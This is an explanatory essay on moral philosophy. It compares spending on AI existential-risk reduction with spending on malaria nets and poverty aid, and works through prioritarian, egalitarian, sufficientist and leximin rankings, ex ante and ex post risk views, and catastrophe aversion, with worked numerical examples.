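# Giving extra weight to the worst-off when comparing AI risk with global poverty

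## The comparison and the moral views it involves

Prioritarians and egalitarians think the value of a benefit depends on who receives it as well as on its size. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, while egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Both views are relevant when donors and governments choose whether to spend a sum of money on malaria nets or cash for very poor people, or on lowering the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been.

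Much of the case for spending on AI risk comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A simpler case counts only the people alive now, all of whom would die in an extinction. Giving extra weight to the worst-off may be a reason to buy bed nets instead, but the very poor would die in an extinction too. "Extra weight for the worst-off" also covers several views, which conflict even over where one family should live.

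### What the money can buy

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026. The Bank defines this as living on less than $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for what money buys in each country. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* explains that this low line reflects how the poorest countries define poverty. 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day. For 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, the World Bank (2026) counted 824 million people in extreme poverty in its September update. The rate has barely changed since 2019.

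The health charities with the strongest evidence save a life for a few thousand dollars. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists four programmes at $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, for money that GiveWell directed in 2022 to 2024. Vitamin A supplements are the cheapest and malaria nets the most expensive. GiveWell has since approved its largest grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. This best guess has a wide margin of error. GiveWell estimates that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times.

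GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* page of December 2024 estimates that a set of mosquito-net campaigns is 9 to 19 times as cost-effective as unconditional cash transfers, which poor households can spend as they like. The people whom nets save are mostly very young. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, written for the funder Coefficient Giving, Reid (2026) reports that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 95% of them in Africa, and that three-quarters of those who died in Africa were children under five. Reid also expects each further dollar to do somewhat less good as more money arrives.

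The figures for AI risk are much less certain, and they are answers to different questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard, was asked nearly the same question beforehand and gave a mean of 50.5%. Much of that gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys.

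Some people at the AI laboratories give higher estimates than the surveyed researchers. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects a few of these. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are personal estimates that differ in their time limits and conditions.

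Lower thresholds for "catastrophe" yield higher probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold of more than a tenth of the world's population dying. For current systems, METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in October 2026 that its best guess was to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

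These numbers give the level of the risk, but a donor needs to know how far a given sum would lower it. At $5,000 a life, a million dollars of nets saves 200 people. An extinction would kill the 8.3 billion or so people now alive. So on a plain count of deaths, AI safety work matches the nets if a million dollars lowers the chance of extinction by 200 in 8.3 billion, or about one in 40 million. Trials have measured what nets do, but no trial can measure whether AI safety work has this effect. The moral views below change the plain count of deaths but do not reduce that uncertainty.

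### The rankings and their formulas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the main views in one notation. The same N people exist in each possible outcome x, y and so on. The well-being of person 1 in outcome x is written w₁(x), that of person 2 is w₂(x), and so on. Well-being here means how well a person's whole life goes for that person, so someone who lived in comfort but died very young may count among the worst off.

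Utilitarians rank outcomes by the plain sum:

U(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x)

Prioritarians pass each number through a function g before adding:

P(x) = g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(w_N(x))

The function g always rises, so a gain to anyone is an improvement, but it rises ever more slowly (it is strictly concave), so a gain of one unit adds more to the total when it goes to someone lower down. Many functions fit that description, which makes prioritarianism a family of rankings. A common choice is the form that carries the name of the economist Anthony Atkinson:

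g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with g(w) = ln w when γ = 1

The number γ is the priority parameter. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to w itself, and the view is utilitarian. When γ is above zero, a small gain to a person at level w has weight w^(−γ). At γ = 1, a small gain to someone at level 10 counts four times as much as an equal gain to someone at level 40, and at γ = 2 it counts sixteen times as much. The formula requires well-being numbers above zero and a meaningful zero point, since moving the zero point changes every ratio between levels. For γ of 1 or more, g falls without limit as w approaches zero, so lives with very low well-being can dominate the sum.

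Under this weighting, when two people gain the same amount of well-being, the gain to the worse-off person is worth more. This differs from the familiar point that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians already count that in full, because the poor person's well-being rises by more. Priority adds further weight to that gain.

Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, at least when the people who have less are not to blame for it. Held alone, that principle would see nothing to choose between everyone living equally well and everyone living equally badly. So its defenders pair it with a concern for total well-being, and a simple version subtracts a penalty for inequality:

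E(x) = U(x) − a·I(x)

Here I(x) measures the inequality in the outcome and a sets how much it matters.

Sufficientism sets a threshold t at which a person has enough. It ranks outcomes first by the sum of g(w), with everyone's well-being capped at t so that only shortfalls matter. It breaks ties by the plain sum of well-being, counting everyone below t as if they were at t. Any improvement below t therefore outweighs any improvement above it.

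Leximin selects the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. If the worst-off people are equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on upward. This tie-breaking rule distinguishes it from maximin, which compares only the worst-off.

All of these formulas compare outcomes that are certain to happen to a fixed set of people. A donor choosing between nets and AI safety faces uncertain outcomes, and so must decide whether to weigh people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or how they fare in each possible result (ex post). The set of people isn't fixed either, because extinction changes who will ever exist.

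### Nagel's two children

Philosophers often separate the views with a case from Thomas Nagel's 1979 essay "Equality". Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The family can move to a city, where the second child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child will flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Derek Parfit added numbers to the case in his 1991 Lindley Lecture, which set off the modern debate about priority. The healthy child ends up at 20 and the other at 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb.

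Nagel called moving to the city the egalitarian decision. Parfit agreed that equality could justify the move but offered a different reason, which he named the Priority View: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." The table applies each formula to Parfit's numbers, measuring inequality as the gap between the children.

| View | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
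| Utilitarian | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
| Telic egalitarian, a = 0.5 | 25 | 26 | Suburb |
| Telic egalitarian, a = 0.8 | 22 | 21.2 | City |
| Sufficientist, threshold 8 | Tie, then 30 | Tie, then 34 | Suburb |
| Sufficientist, threshold 12 | Second child 2 short | Second child 3 short | City |
| Leximin | Worst-off at 10 | Worst-off at 9 | City |

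Prioritarianism alone does not settle where to live, because the answer depends on the weights. Adler and Norheim make the same point in *Prioritarianism in Practice*. With the Atkinson form, the parent prefers the city only when γ is above about 1.88, so a parent who gives the worse-off child serious priority, at γ = 1, still moves to the suburb. Even at γ = 2 the preference for the city is fragile, because raising the first child's level in the suburb from 25 to 26 makes the suburb the better choice again. Similarly, someone who says only "I give priority to the worst-off" will not have said enough to rank nets against AI risk.

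When γ is high enough, prioritarianism starts to resemble leximin. At γ = 4, no gain to the first child, however large, outweighs the second child's single point. But the number of people still matters. Three children in the first child's position, each gaining enough, would make the suburb the better choice again, whereas under leximin no number of them would.

Leximin is usually criticized for this absoluteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh should get the pill, even if thousands of others go uncured. Sufficientism has a similar implication at its threshold, where a tiny gain to one person just below the line outweighs huge gains to any number of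 people just above it. This disregard for numbers matters a great deal when the choice is between saving a few hundred lives and slightly reducing a risk to eight billion people.

### The transfer principle and separability

The views differ mainly in which of two conditions they satisfy. Under the first, the Pigou-Dalton or transfer principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the loss equals the gain, the gap between the two shrinks and nobody else is affected. Take four people at (10, 2, 25, 5) and move three units from the first to the second, giving (7, 5, 25, 5). The total is 42 both times, so utilitarians are indifferent. Prioritarians prefer the second list for any γ above zero, and so do defenders of leximin. Sufficientism violates the principle when both people are above the threshold, because it only sums well-being there.

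The legal theorist Matthew Adler defends the Pigou-Dalton principle by appealing to people's claims. He argues that each person has a claim to the outcome in which he or she is better off. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the two people stand to gain or lose the same amount, so if level of well-being has any bearing on the strength of a claim, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. A utilitarian can deny that it has any bearing and hold that equal stakes make equal claims, however well off each person already is. Adler's argument doesn't refute that position, but it does identify the premise a utilitarian has to reject.

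Lara Buchak reaches the transfer principle by a different argument. She considers someone judging a society without knowing which of its members they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If they are cautious about risk, they will give extra weight to the chance of being near the bottom. On Buchak's theory of caution, the weights depend on rank, with the largest going to whoever is worst off, a smaller one to the next person up, and so on. Economists call such a rule a generalized Gini ranking.

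Rank-based weights violate separability, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Suppose a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick, who lives far away, stays at 70 either way. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the bottom up, the status quo scores 390 and the policy 392, so the policy is better. If Rick is at 10 instead, the status quo scores 230 and the policy 228, so the policy is worse, even though nothing has changed for Able or Baker. Prioritarians avoid this because Rick adds the same g(w) to both totals. They support the policy at γ = 2 and oppose it at γ = 1, regardless of how well off Rick is.

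Parfit made a version of this complaint against the view that what matters is average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Separability is a great practical help to a charity buying nets, because it lets the charity ignore billions of people whom its nets don't affect. It helps less with AI risk, because extinction would affect everyone alive, so separability lets us ignore only people who have already died.

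### Absolute level and comparison

Separability is also the deeper difference between priority and equality. Egalitarians care about how people's lives compare, while prioritarians care about how badly off each person is, regardless of who else exists. Parfit used the analogy of altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley.

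Recent history gives a rough example of how prioritarians and telic egalitarians differ. World consumption has risen 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. For simplicity, we can treat the extreme poor as one group whose level stayed the same while everyone else's rose. A prioritarian sees a modest improvement, since other people gained and nobody lost, and thinks a benefit to the poor matters exactly as much as it did in 1990. A telic egalitarian thinks the wider gap made things worse in one respect and has to weigh that against the gains.

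A prioritarian and an egalitarian can still agree on every verdict. The Decomposition Theorem shows that any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. In Nagel's case with γ = 1, the city's unevenly spread total of 30 is worth as much as 28.3 shared equally, so the penalty is 1.7. The suburb's 34 is worth as much as 30 shared equally, so the penalty is 4. An egalitarian who subtracted those penalties would make the same choices as the prioritarian.

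Egalitarians and prioritarians would have different reasons for favouring the worst-off, and Parfit thought the difference mattered. The levelling down objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off while benefiting no one is in one way an improvement. Prioritarians don't have to accept this, because on the Priority View a loss to a rich person matters less than the same loss to a poor person but is still in no way good.

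## How priority to the worse-off values deaths in an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill everyone in extreme poverty, including the children who sleep under donated bed nets. So concern for the worst-off does not by itself favour aid over work on AI risk. If a million dollars spent on AI safety prevented as many deaths in expectation as a million dollars spent on nets, it would prevent about 200. About 90 of those would be deaths of people living on less than $8.30 a day, including about 20 in extreme poverty.

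This shows that AI work helps the poor, but it may still help them less per dollar than nets do. If everyone whom nets save is extremely poor, a donor who cares only about extreme poverty will compare 20 deaths prevented by AI work with 200 prevented by nets. For that donor, AI work would have to be ten times as effective to match nets, lowering the chance of extinction by about one in four million. Prioritarians give the better-off some weight too, so they need to know how much more a poor person's death counts than a rich person's. We can simplify this question by counting only people now alive and applying the function g to how each life turns out.

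### When a poor person's death counts for more

Death reduces a person's lifetime well-being from M, the total if the person lives on, to C, the total if life ends now. Prioritarians value saving that person at g(M) − g(C). A richer person usually has a higher C, which lowers the value of the rescue, but also tends to lose more by dying, because the remaining years would be better and often more numerous.

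In an invented example, a poor adult has a lifetime well-being of 15 so far and would reach 25 if they survived, while a rich adult has 40 and would reach 70.

| Weighting | Poor adult's loss | Rich adult's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 10 | 30 |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 1.13 | 2.04 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| γ = 2 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

With moderate priority to the worse-off, the rich adult's death is still the greater loss, but by a smaller margin. With a logarithm (γ = 1), only the ratio of M to C matters, and the rich adult's total would grow by a factor of 1.75 and the poor adult's by 1.67. The poor adult's death becomes the greater loss once γ passes about 1.09, and at γ = 2 it counts about two and a half times as much as the rich adult's.

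US data show the same pattern. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, modelled 25 groups of Americans by age and income, and calculated the value of slightly reducing each person's risk of dying that year. A utilitarian would value the reduction 1.8 times as much for a 30-year-old in the richest fifth as for one in the poorest fifth. At γ = 1, income makes almost no difference, and at γ = 2, the reduction is worth 1.8 times as much for the poorer person.

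Adler also asks how much a safety programme could cost and still be worthwhile. The programme cuts the risk of death by five in 100,000 for one fifth of the population, and everyone shares the cost equally. Utilitarians would accept up to $36 per person if the beneficiaries were the poorest fifth and $68 if they were the richest. Under prioritarianism with γ = 2, the limits are $118 for the poorest fifth and $67 for the richest.

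These results depend on where the zero point of the well-being scale is set. Adler's model sets it at an income of $1,000 a year, so an extra year at that income adds nothing to a life. This matters little in a study of Americans, whose poorest fifth average about $22,000 in the model. But the extreme poverty line is $3.00 a day, or $1,095 a year. On the same scale, a year at that line would be worth about one thirty-fourth of a year in the poorest American fifth. Given equal ages and lifespans, a utilitarian would then count one death in that fifth as heavily as 34 deaths at the poverty line. At γ = 1 the deaths would count equally, and at γ = 2 the poor person's would count 34 times as much. People living on less than $1,000 a year would gain nothing from living longer, which few people would accept. A global comparison needs a lower zero point, and market data can't determine where it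 should be.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people now alive should want AI that far exceeds human abilities to arrive. He argues that priority to the worse-off favours an earlier date, because badly-off people have less to lose if it goes badly and more to gain if it goes well. He also notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. There is still a gap in average remaining years of life, but it is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

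### Small children and fair innings

Bed nets mostly save small children, and a whole-life view values their deaths very differently from adults' deaths. Suppose a child who dies at two has a lifetime total of 1 at death and would have reached 25, like the poor adult above. Without weighting, the child's loss is 24, compared with 30 for the rich adult. The child's weighted loss is about twice the rich adult's with a square root, about six times with a logarithm, and about 90 times at γ = 2.

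The figure of 90 would double if the child's total well-being at death were 0.5 instead of 1, because g is so steep near zero. A prioritarian with a high γ therefore has to decide exactly how much well-being a two-year-old has had, and whether nets rank above AI work may depend on the answer.

Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler likewise count the young among the worst-off when they look at whole lives. This resembles the older "fair innings" argument in health ethics. In 1985 the philosopher John Harris argued that everyone should have an equal chance of reaching some threshold of life. He treated years beyond it as a bonus that society may withhold when others need help to reach the threshold. Greg Bognar later described a case in which a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. The benefit is the same, but fairness seems to favour the 20-year-old.

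*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea exact by requiring that, when two people differ only in age, a given gain in expected lifetime well-being count for more if it goes to the younger one. The paper proves that prioritarianism meets this requirement whether it weighs people's prospects beforehand or how their lives turn out. If each year of life adds one unit in Bognar's case, the younger patient's ten years count three times as much as the older patient's at γ = 1 and about nine times as much at γ = 2. The weight declines gradually as a life gets longer, with no threshold like the one in Harris's version.

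Bostrom objects to giving people priority merely because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks they have equally strong claims to it. Whole-life prioritarians can agree, because the therapy would extend either person's life from 30 years to 50. On their view, the young have a stronger claim when they would otherwise die young, as the victims of malaria do.

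The case for nets faces a more serious challenge from philosophers who think an infant's death is less bad than an older child's. Jeff McMahan argues that death is worse for people who are more closely connected, through memory, desires and character, to the future they lose. Infants have hardly any such connections. Joseph Millum, who holds a related view called gradualism, multiplies the life lost by a fraction that reflects the child's development. He and his colleagues argue that any discount after about age five is hard to justify.

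Adler tests this disagreement with a one-year-old, Ike, and a ten-year-old, Ollie, either of whom would live to 70 if saved. Anyone who counts well-being from birth, prefers more of it and treats everyone impartially must save Ike, however much priority they give to the worse-off. Gradualists can save Ollie. Adler shows that prioritarians can too, if they start the lifetime total at a later age, such as five, and require a life to exceed a certain level before it adds value. He does not choose between the two approaches.

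Gradualists would discount many of the deaths that bed nets prevent because the victims are so young. Most of the people whom extinction would kill are older, and gradualists would not discount their deaths. So someone who rejects the whole-life view of infant death has less reason to prefer bed nets to AI work.

### How much the weighting can change

Even very strong priority has a limited effect on the comparison, because people like aid's beneficiaries are also among those whom a catastrophe would kill. Suppose that, for the same money, aid prevents A deaths and AI work prevents D deaths in expectation. On a plain count, AI work is D/A times as good as aid. Now let each death that aid prevents carry weight k, while deaths of other people carry weight 1. If people like aid's beneficiaries are a share s of those a catastrophe would kill, the weighted ratio is:

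D × (s × k + (1 − s)) / (A × k) = (D/A) × (s + (1 − s)/k)

Priority therefore multiplies the relative value of AI work by s + (1 − s)/k. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but s does not change, so the multiplier never falls below s.

The table gives the multiplier for s = 0.1, roughly the share of the world's people in extreme poverty, and s = 0.01, an assumed share for young children in poor countries. The weights of 2, 6 and 90 are roughly those of the two-year-old's death relative to the rich adult's under the square root, the logarithm and γ = 2, respectively. Like the cases they come from, the results are illustrations, not estimates.

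| Weight k | Multiplier, s = 0.1 | Multiplier, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| Without limit | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Giving priority to the worse-off can reduce the value of AI work relative to aid by at most a factor of 10 if aid's beneficiaries are as common as the extreme poor, and by up to a factor of 100 if they are only young children in poor countries. In the second case, a logarithmic priority function gives a reduction of less than a factor of six.

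The value of s depends on which features of aid's beneficiaries justify the extra weight. On a whole-life view, malaria's victims have a strong claim mainly because they die so young. Extinction would kill every small child, including those in rich countries, so they would have a similar claim. Counting them raises s, which strengthens the case for work on AI risk. The formula also understates that case by giving every other victim a weight of 1, although at γ = 2 a poor adult's death counts for more than a rich adult's.

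If the catastrophe came 20 years from now, today's two-year-olds would be 22, and the small children who died in it would be people who do not exist yet. A donor who counts only people now alive would have to leave them out. For small children, s would then be zero, and the multiplier would be 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows. But the same rule would also exclude some of the children whom nets protect, since a net that a charity hands out two years from now will protect some who have not yet been conceived. A donor who counts those children has little reason to ignore the ones who would die in a later extinction.

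The floor also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. A lesser disaster might spare the poorest or harm them most, and either would change s.

### Whether present deaths are enough

Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would prevent about 83 million deaths in expectation. At $5,000 a life, saving that many people with bed nets would cost about $415 billion, if the cost per life never rose. On an unweighted count of people now alive, AI work therefore prevents more deaths per dollar than nets if it can lower the risk by a point for less than that. People who disagree about whether present deaths justify ranking AI risk first disagree mostly about what lowering the risk would cost.

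Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war even if future generations don't matter. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

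Shulman and Thornley's conclusion concerns what a government should pay to protect its own citizens, which is an easier test for AI work to pass than a comparison with nets. Rich governments commonly spend millions of dollars to prevent one death at home. A programme that prevents deaths for $1 million each would be good value by that standard, but per dollar it would prevent only one two-hundredth as many deaths as nets at $5,000 a life. A donor who counts only present people can therefore accept their conclusion about government budgets and still be right to buy nets.

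Diminishing returns and delay both raise the effective cost of AI work. A donor today adds to what others have already spent, and the early money can go to the most promising projects, so the next million dollars may achieve far less than the average million so far. Shulman and Thornley cite projections that about 6% of Americans now alive will die of other causes within a decade, and those who remain will have fewer years left to lose. A bed net, by contrast, protects a child within a year or two.

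If we count only people alive today, we also have to count the good that AI might do them. Bostrom assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, could extend this to 1,400 years. On those figures, launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not call its stance the correct one, but thought it could be part of a more complex view.

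Bostrom's paper is about when to build superintelligence and does not compare AI safety with aid, but it bears on what kind of safety work a donor should fund. About 170,000 people die every day, so on his assumptions, work that reduces risk by delaying AI does great harm to people alive today, especially the old and the sick. Work that makes AI safer without delaying it avoids that harm. The prospect of very long lives also makes bed nets more valuable, because a child who survives malaria could live to benefit too. But it reduces the extra weight given to the young. If both the two-year-old and the rich adult in the earlier example would otherwise reach a lifetime total of 1,400, the child's death counts about twice as much as the adult's at γ = 1, down from six times.

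Without such long lives, and with s at 0.01, priority to the worse-off lowers the break-even cost of a one-percentage-point reduction from $415 billion to about $73 billion at γ = 1 and about $9 billion at γ = 2. A donor who thinks the reduction would cost $20 billion should therefore prefer AI work at γ = 1 and nets at γ = 2. If the donor thinks it would cost $500 billion, nets are the better choice even with no priority to the worse-off.

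## Whether it matters that everyone shares the same risk

A large bed-net campaign is almost sure to save some lives, while a donation to AI safety will very probably save none but has a tiny chance of saving everyone. So far, apart from differences in the victims' age and wealth, cutting the chance of extinction by one in 40 million has counted the same as preventing 200 deaths. But the risk of dying from malaria falls mainly on small children in poor countries, who die separately, whereas everyone shares the risk of extinction and would die together.

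Whether prioritarians care about either difference depends on when they apply the function g. Ex ante prioritarians first work out each person's expected well-being, meaning the average over the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and then apply g and add. Ex post prioritarians apply g to how people fare in each possible result, add those numbers up, and only then take the average. With E for the probability-weighted average, the formulas are:

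Ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + … + g(E[w_N])

Ex post: E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)]

The weights for deaths in the previous section were ex post because they came from comparing g for a completed life with g for a life cut short.

### Two people and a coin

Suppose Ann and Bob will each have a lifetime well-being of 64 if they survive this year and 16 if they don't. Under "shared fate", a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. Under "lottery", the toss decides which of them dies. Under "fixed victim", Bob dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in every case. In the table, g is the square root, and the penalty for someone averse to catastrophes is the square of the number of deaths.

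| View | Shared fate | Lottery | Fixed victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 12.65 | 12.65 | 12 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ex post egalitarian | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Catastrophe-averse (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ex post prioritarian is indifferent because the formula values each person's outcome separately and then adds the results. Bob's half chance of ending at 16 contributes the same amount whether Ann would die with him or survive. The ex ante prioritarian is also indifferent between shared fate and the lottery, since each person's prospects are the same in both, but objects to singling Bob out.

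That objection goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize is better than handing it to one of two people, even though one person ends up with it either way. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly judge that when two patients need one kidney, it is better if the patient who goes without had a fair chance of getting it. If Diamond is right, ex post prioritarianism omits the value of a fair chance. That omission would also matter for malaria, because a child born where the disease is common never had the same chance of escaping it as a child born in Norway.

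The economist Marc Fleurbaey replies in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) that if losing after a fair lottery is better than losing without one, the well-being numbers were incomplete and should include the good of having had a chance. An ex post view can then prefer the lottery too. This preserves the formula, but someone must decide how much well-being a fair chance is worth to a person who dies anyway.

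### Preferring to share a fate

The ex post egalitarian in the table uses a rule that Fleurbaey defends. For each possible result, the rule finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. If a square root is used to give extra weight to the worse-off, that level is 36 when one person ends at 64 and the other at 16. When both live or both die, they both end at 64 or both at 16, so there is no inequality to penalize and the rule gives the plain average of 64 and 16, which is 40.

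For a donor, this rule favours nets. In a large population where everyone reaches 64 if they live and 16 if they die now, a one in 40 million chance that all of them die counts three-quarters as much as the certain death of one person in every 40 million. At γ = 1 it counts about half as much, and at γ = 2 it counts a quarter as much. The real population is already unequal, which would change these fractions.

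Bereavement is a separate reason to prefer a shared fate. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. He thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether or not they split up, but flying together nearly removes the risk that some of them will mourn the others. Grief lowers well-being, so even a utilitarian can count it. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, unlike the death of a child from malaria, which leaves a family behind.

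### Catastrophe aversion and risk equity

Many people have the opposite reaction and think it especially bad for a great many people to die at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring a less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number stays the same. Unlike maximin over possible results, it depends on more than the worst one. They cite a comparison by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that closely resembles the choice between AI work and nets. One problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, and another is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would address the unlikely one first, because he argues that losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

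Even a slight aversion to many deaths in one event can outweigh the other considerations, because the numbers are so large. One common formula raises the number of deaths in each event to a power. With a power of 1.1, a one in 40 million chance of 8.3 billion deaths counts about ten times as much as 200 separate deaths. With a power of 0.84, which one experiment on road accidents found, it counts about one-fortieth as much. But nobody should extrapolate from accidents that kill a few people a year to the death of everyone, so the experiment does not show which power to use for AI risk.

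Surveys give catastrophe aversion little support. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people accepting catastrophe risk, three show aversion and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 20% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. However, most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and answers can reverse when people are asked about lives saved instead of lives lost. People also find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, which makes the surveys a poor guide to extinction.

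Fleurbaey suspects that aversion to catastrophe appeals to people mainly because a disaster for one generation can prevent later ones from existing. If so, the loss of those generations should be counted directly, and adding catastrophe aversion would count it twice. A donor who counts only people now alive can't appeal to that loss, and needs some other reason to think 8.3 billion deaths at once are worse than the same number of separate deaths.

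Avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with spreading risk fairly, as Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 for independent risks. Suppose two people's chances of dying add up to 100%. If Bob is certain to die and Ann is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance that both die. The chance of two deaths is the product of the two risks, which is largest when they are equal, so spreading the risk more fairly makes a catastrophe more likely. Fleurbaey counts this against catastrophe aversion, since such aversion gives a reason for concentrating risk on a few people.

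Real catastrophes rarely consist of independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend Keeney's result to linked risks and work out when more equity and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. The lottery for Ann and Bob shows why conditions are necessary. It gives them equal chances but never kills both, because one person's death guarantees the other's survival. Extinction combines equal risk with perfect correlation, so it is as fair and as catastrophic as a risk can be. The risk of malaria is shared very unfairly, but its deaths are spread out. Someone who cares about both risk equity and avoiding catastrophe therefore has a reason to prioritize each problem, and has to decide which reason matters more.

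### A child at high risk

Ex ante prioritarians give extra weight to people with bad prospects, including those at high risk of death. Suppose a clinic can either remove a 50% chance of death from one sick child or remove a one in 20,000 chance of death from each of 10,000 people. Either choice prevents half a death in expectation. To isolate the effect of risk, we again assume that everyone has a well-being of 64 if they live and 16 if they die. The ex post prioritarian is indifferent. For the ex ante prioritarian, helping the child is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the 10,000 at γ = 1 and 1.6 times as much at γ = 2, because the child's expected well-being is 40 while everyone else's is almost 64.

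Many people share the concern for those at high risk. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who each face a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer can give everyone a low dose of serum, which cuts each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, which cuts their risk to 5% and leaves the 50 southerners at 15%. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, but 52 of 53 subjects chose equal doses, as an ex ante prioritarian would.

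How much the extra weight for concentrated risk helps the case for nets depends on how high a child's risk is. If a net removed a 2% chance of death, the extra weight would be only about 1.5% at γ = 2. A net campaign reaches mostly children who would have survived anyway, so donors who picture a dying child may greatly overestimate this weight.

Ex ante weighting removes most of the priority that the previous section gave to small children. There, the two-year-old's death counted about six times as much as the rich adult's at γ = 1 and about 90 times as much at γ = 2. When both face small risks, ex ante weighting makes preventing the child's death count only about 2.2 and 6.3 times as much, respectively. The child's expected total is close to that of a full life, so the very steep part of g near zero doesn't affect the weight.

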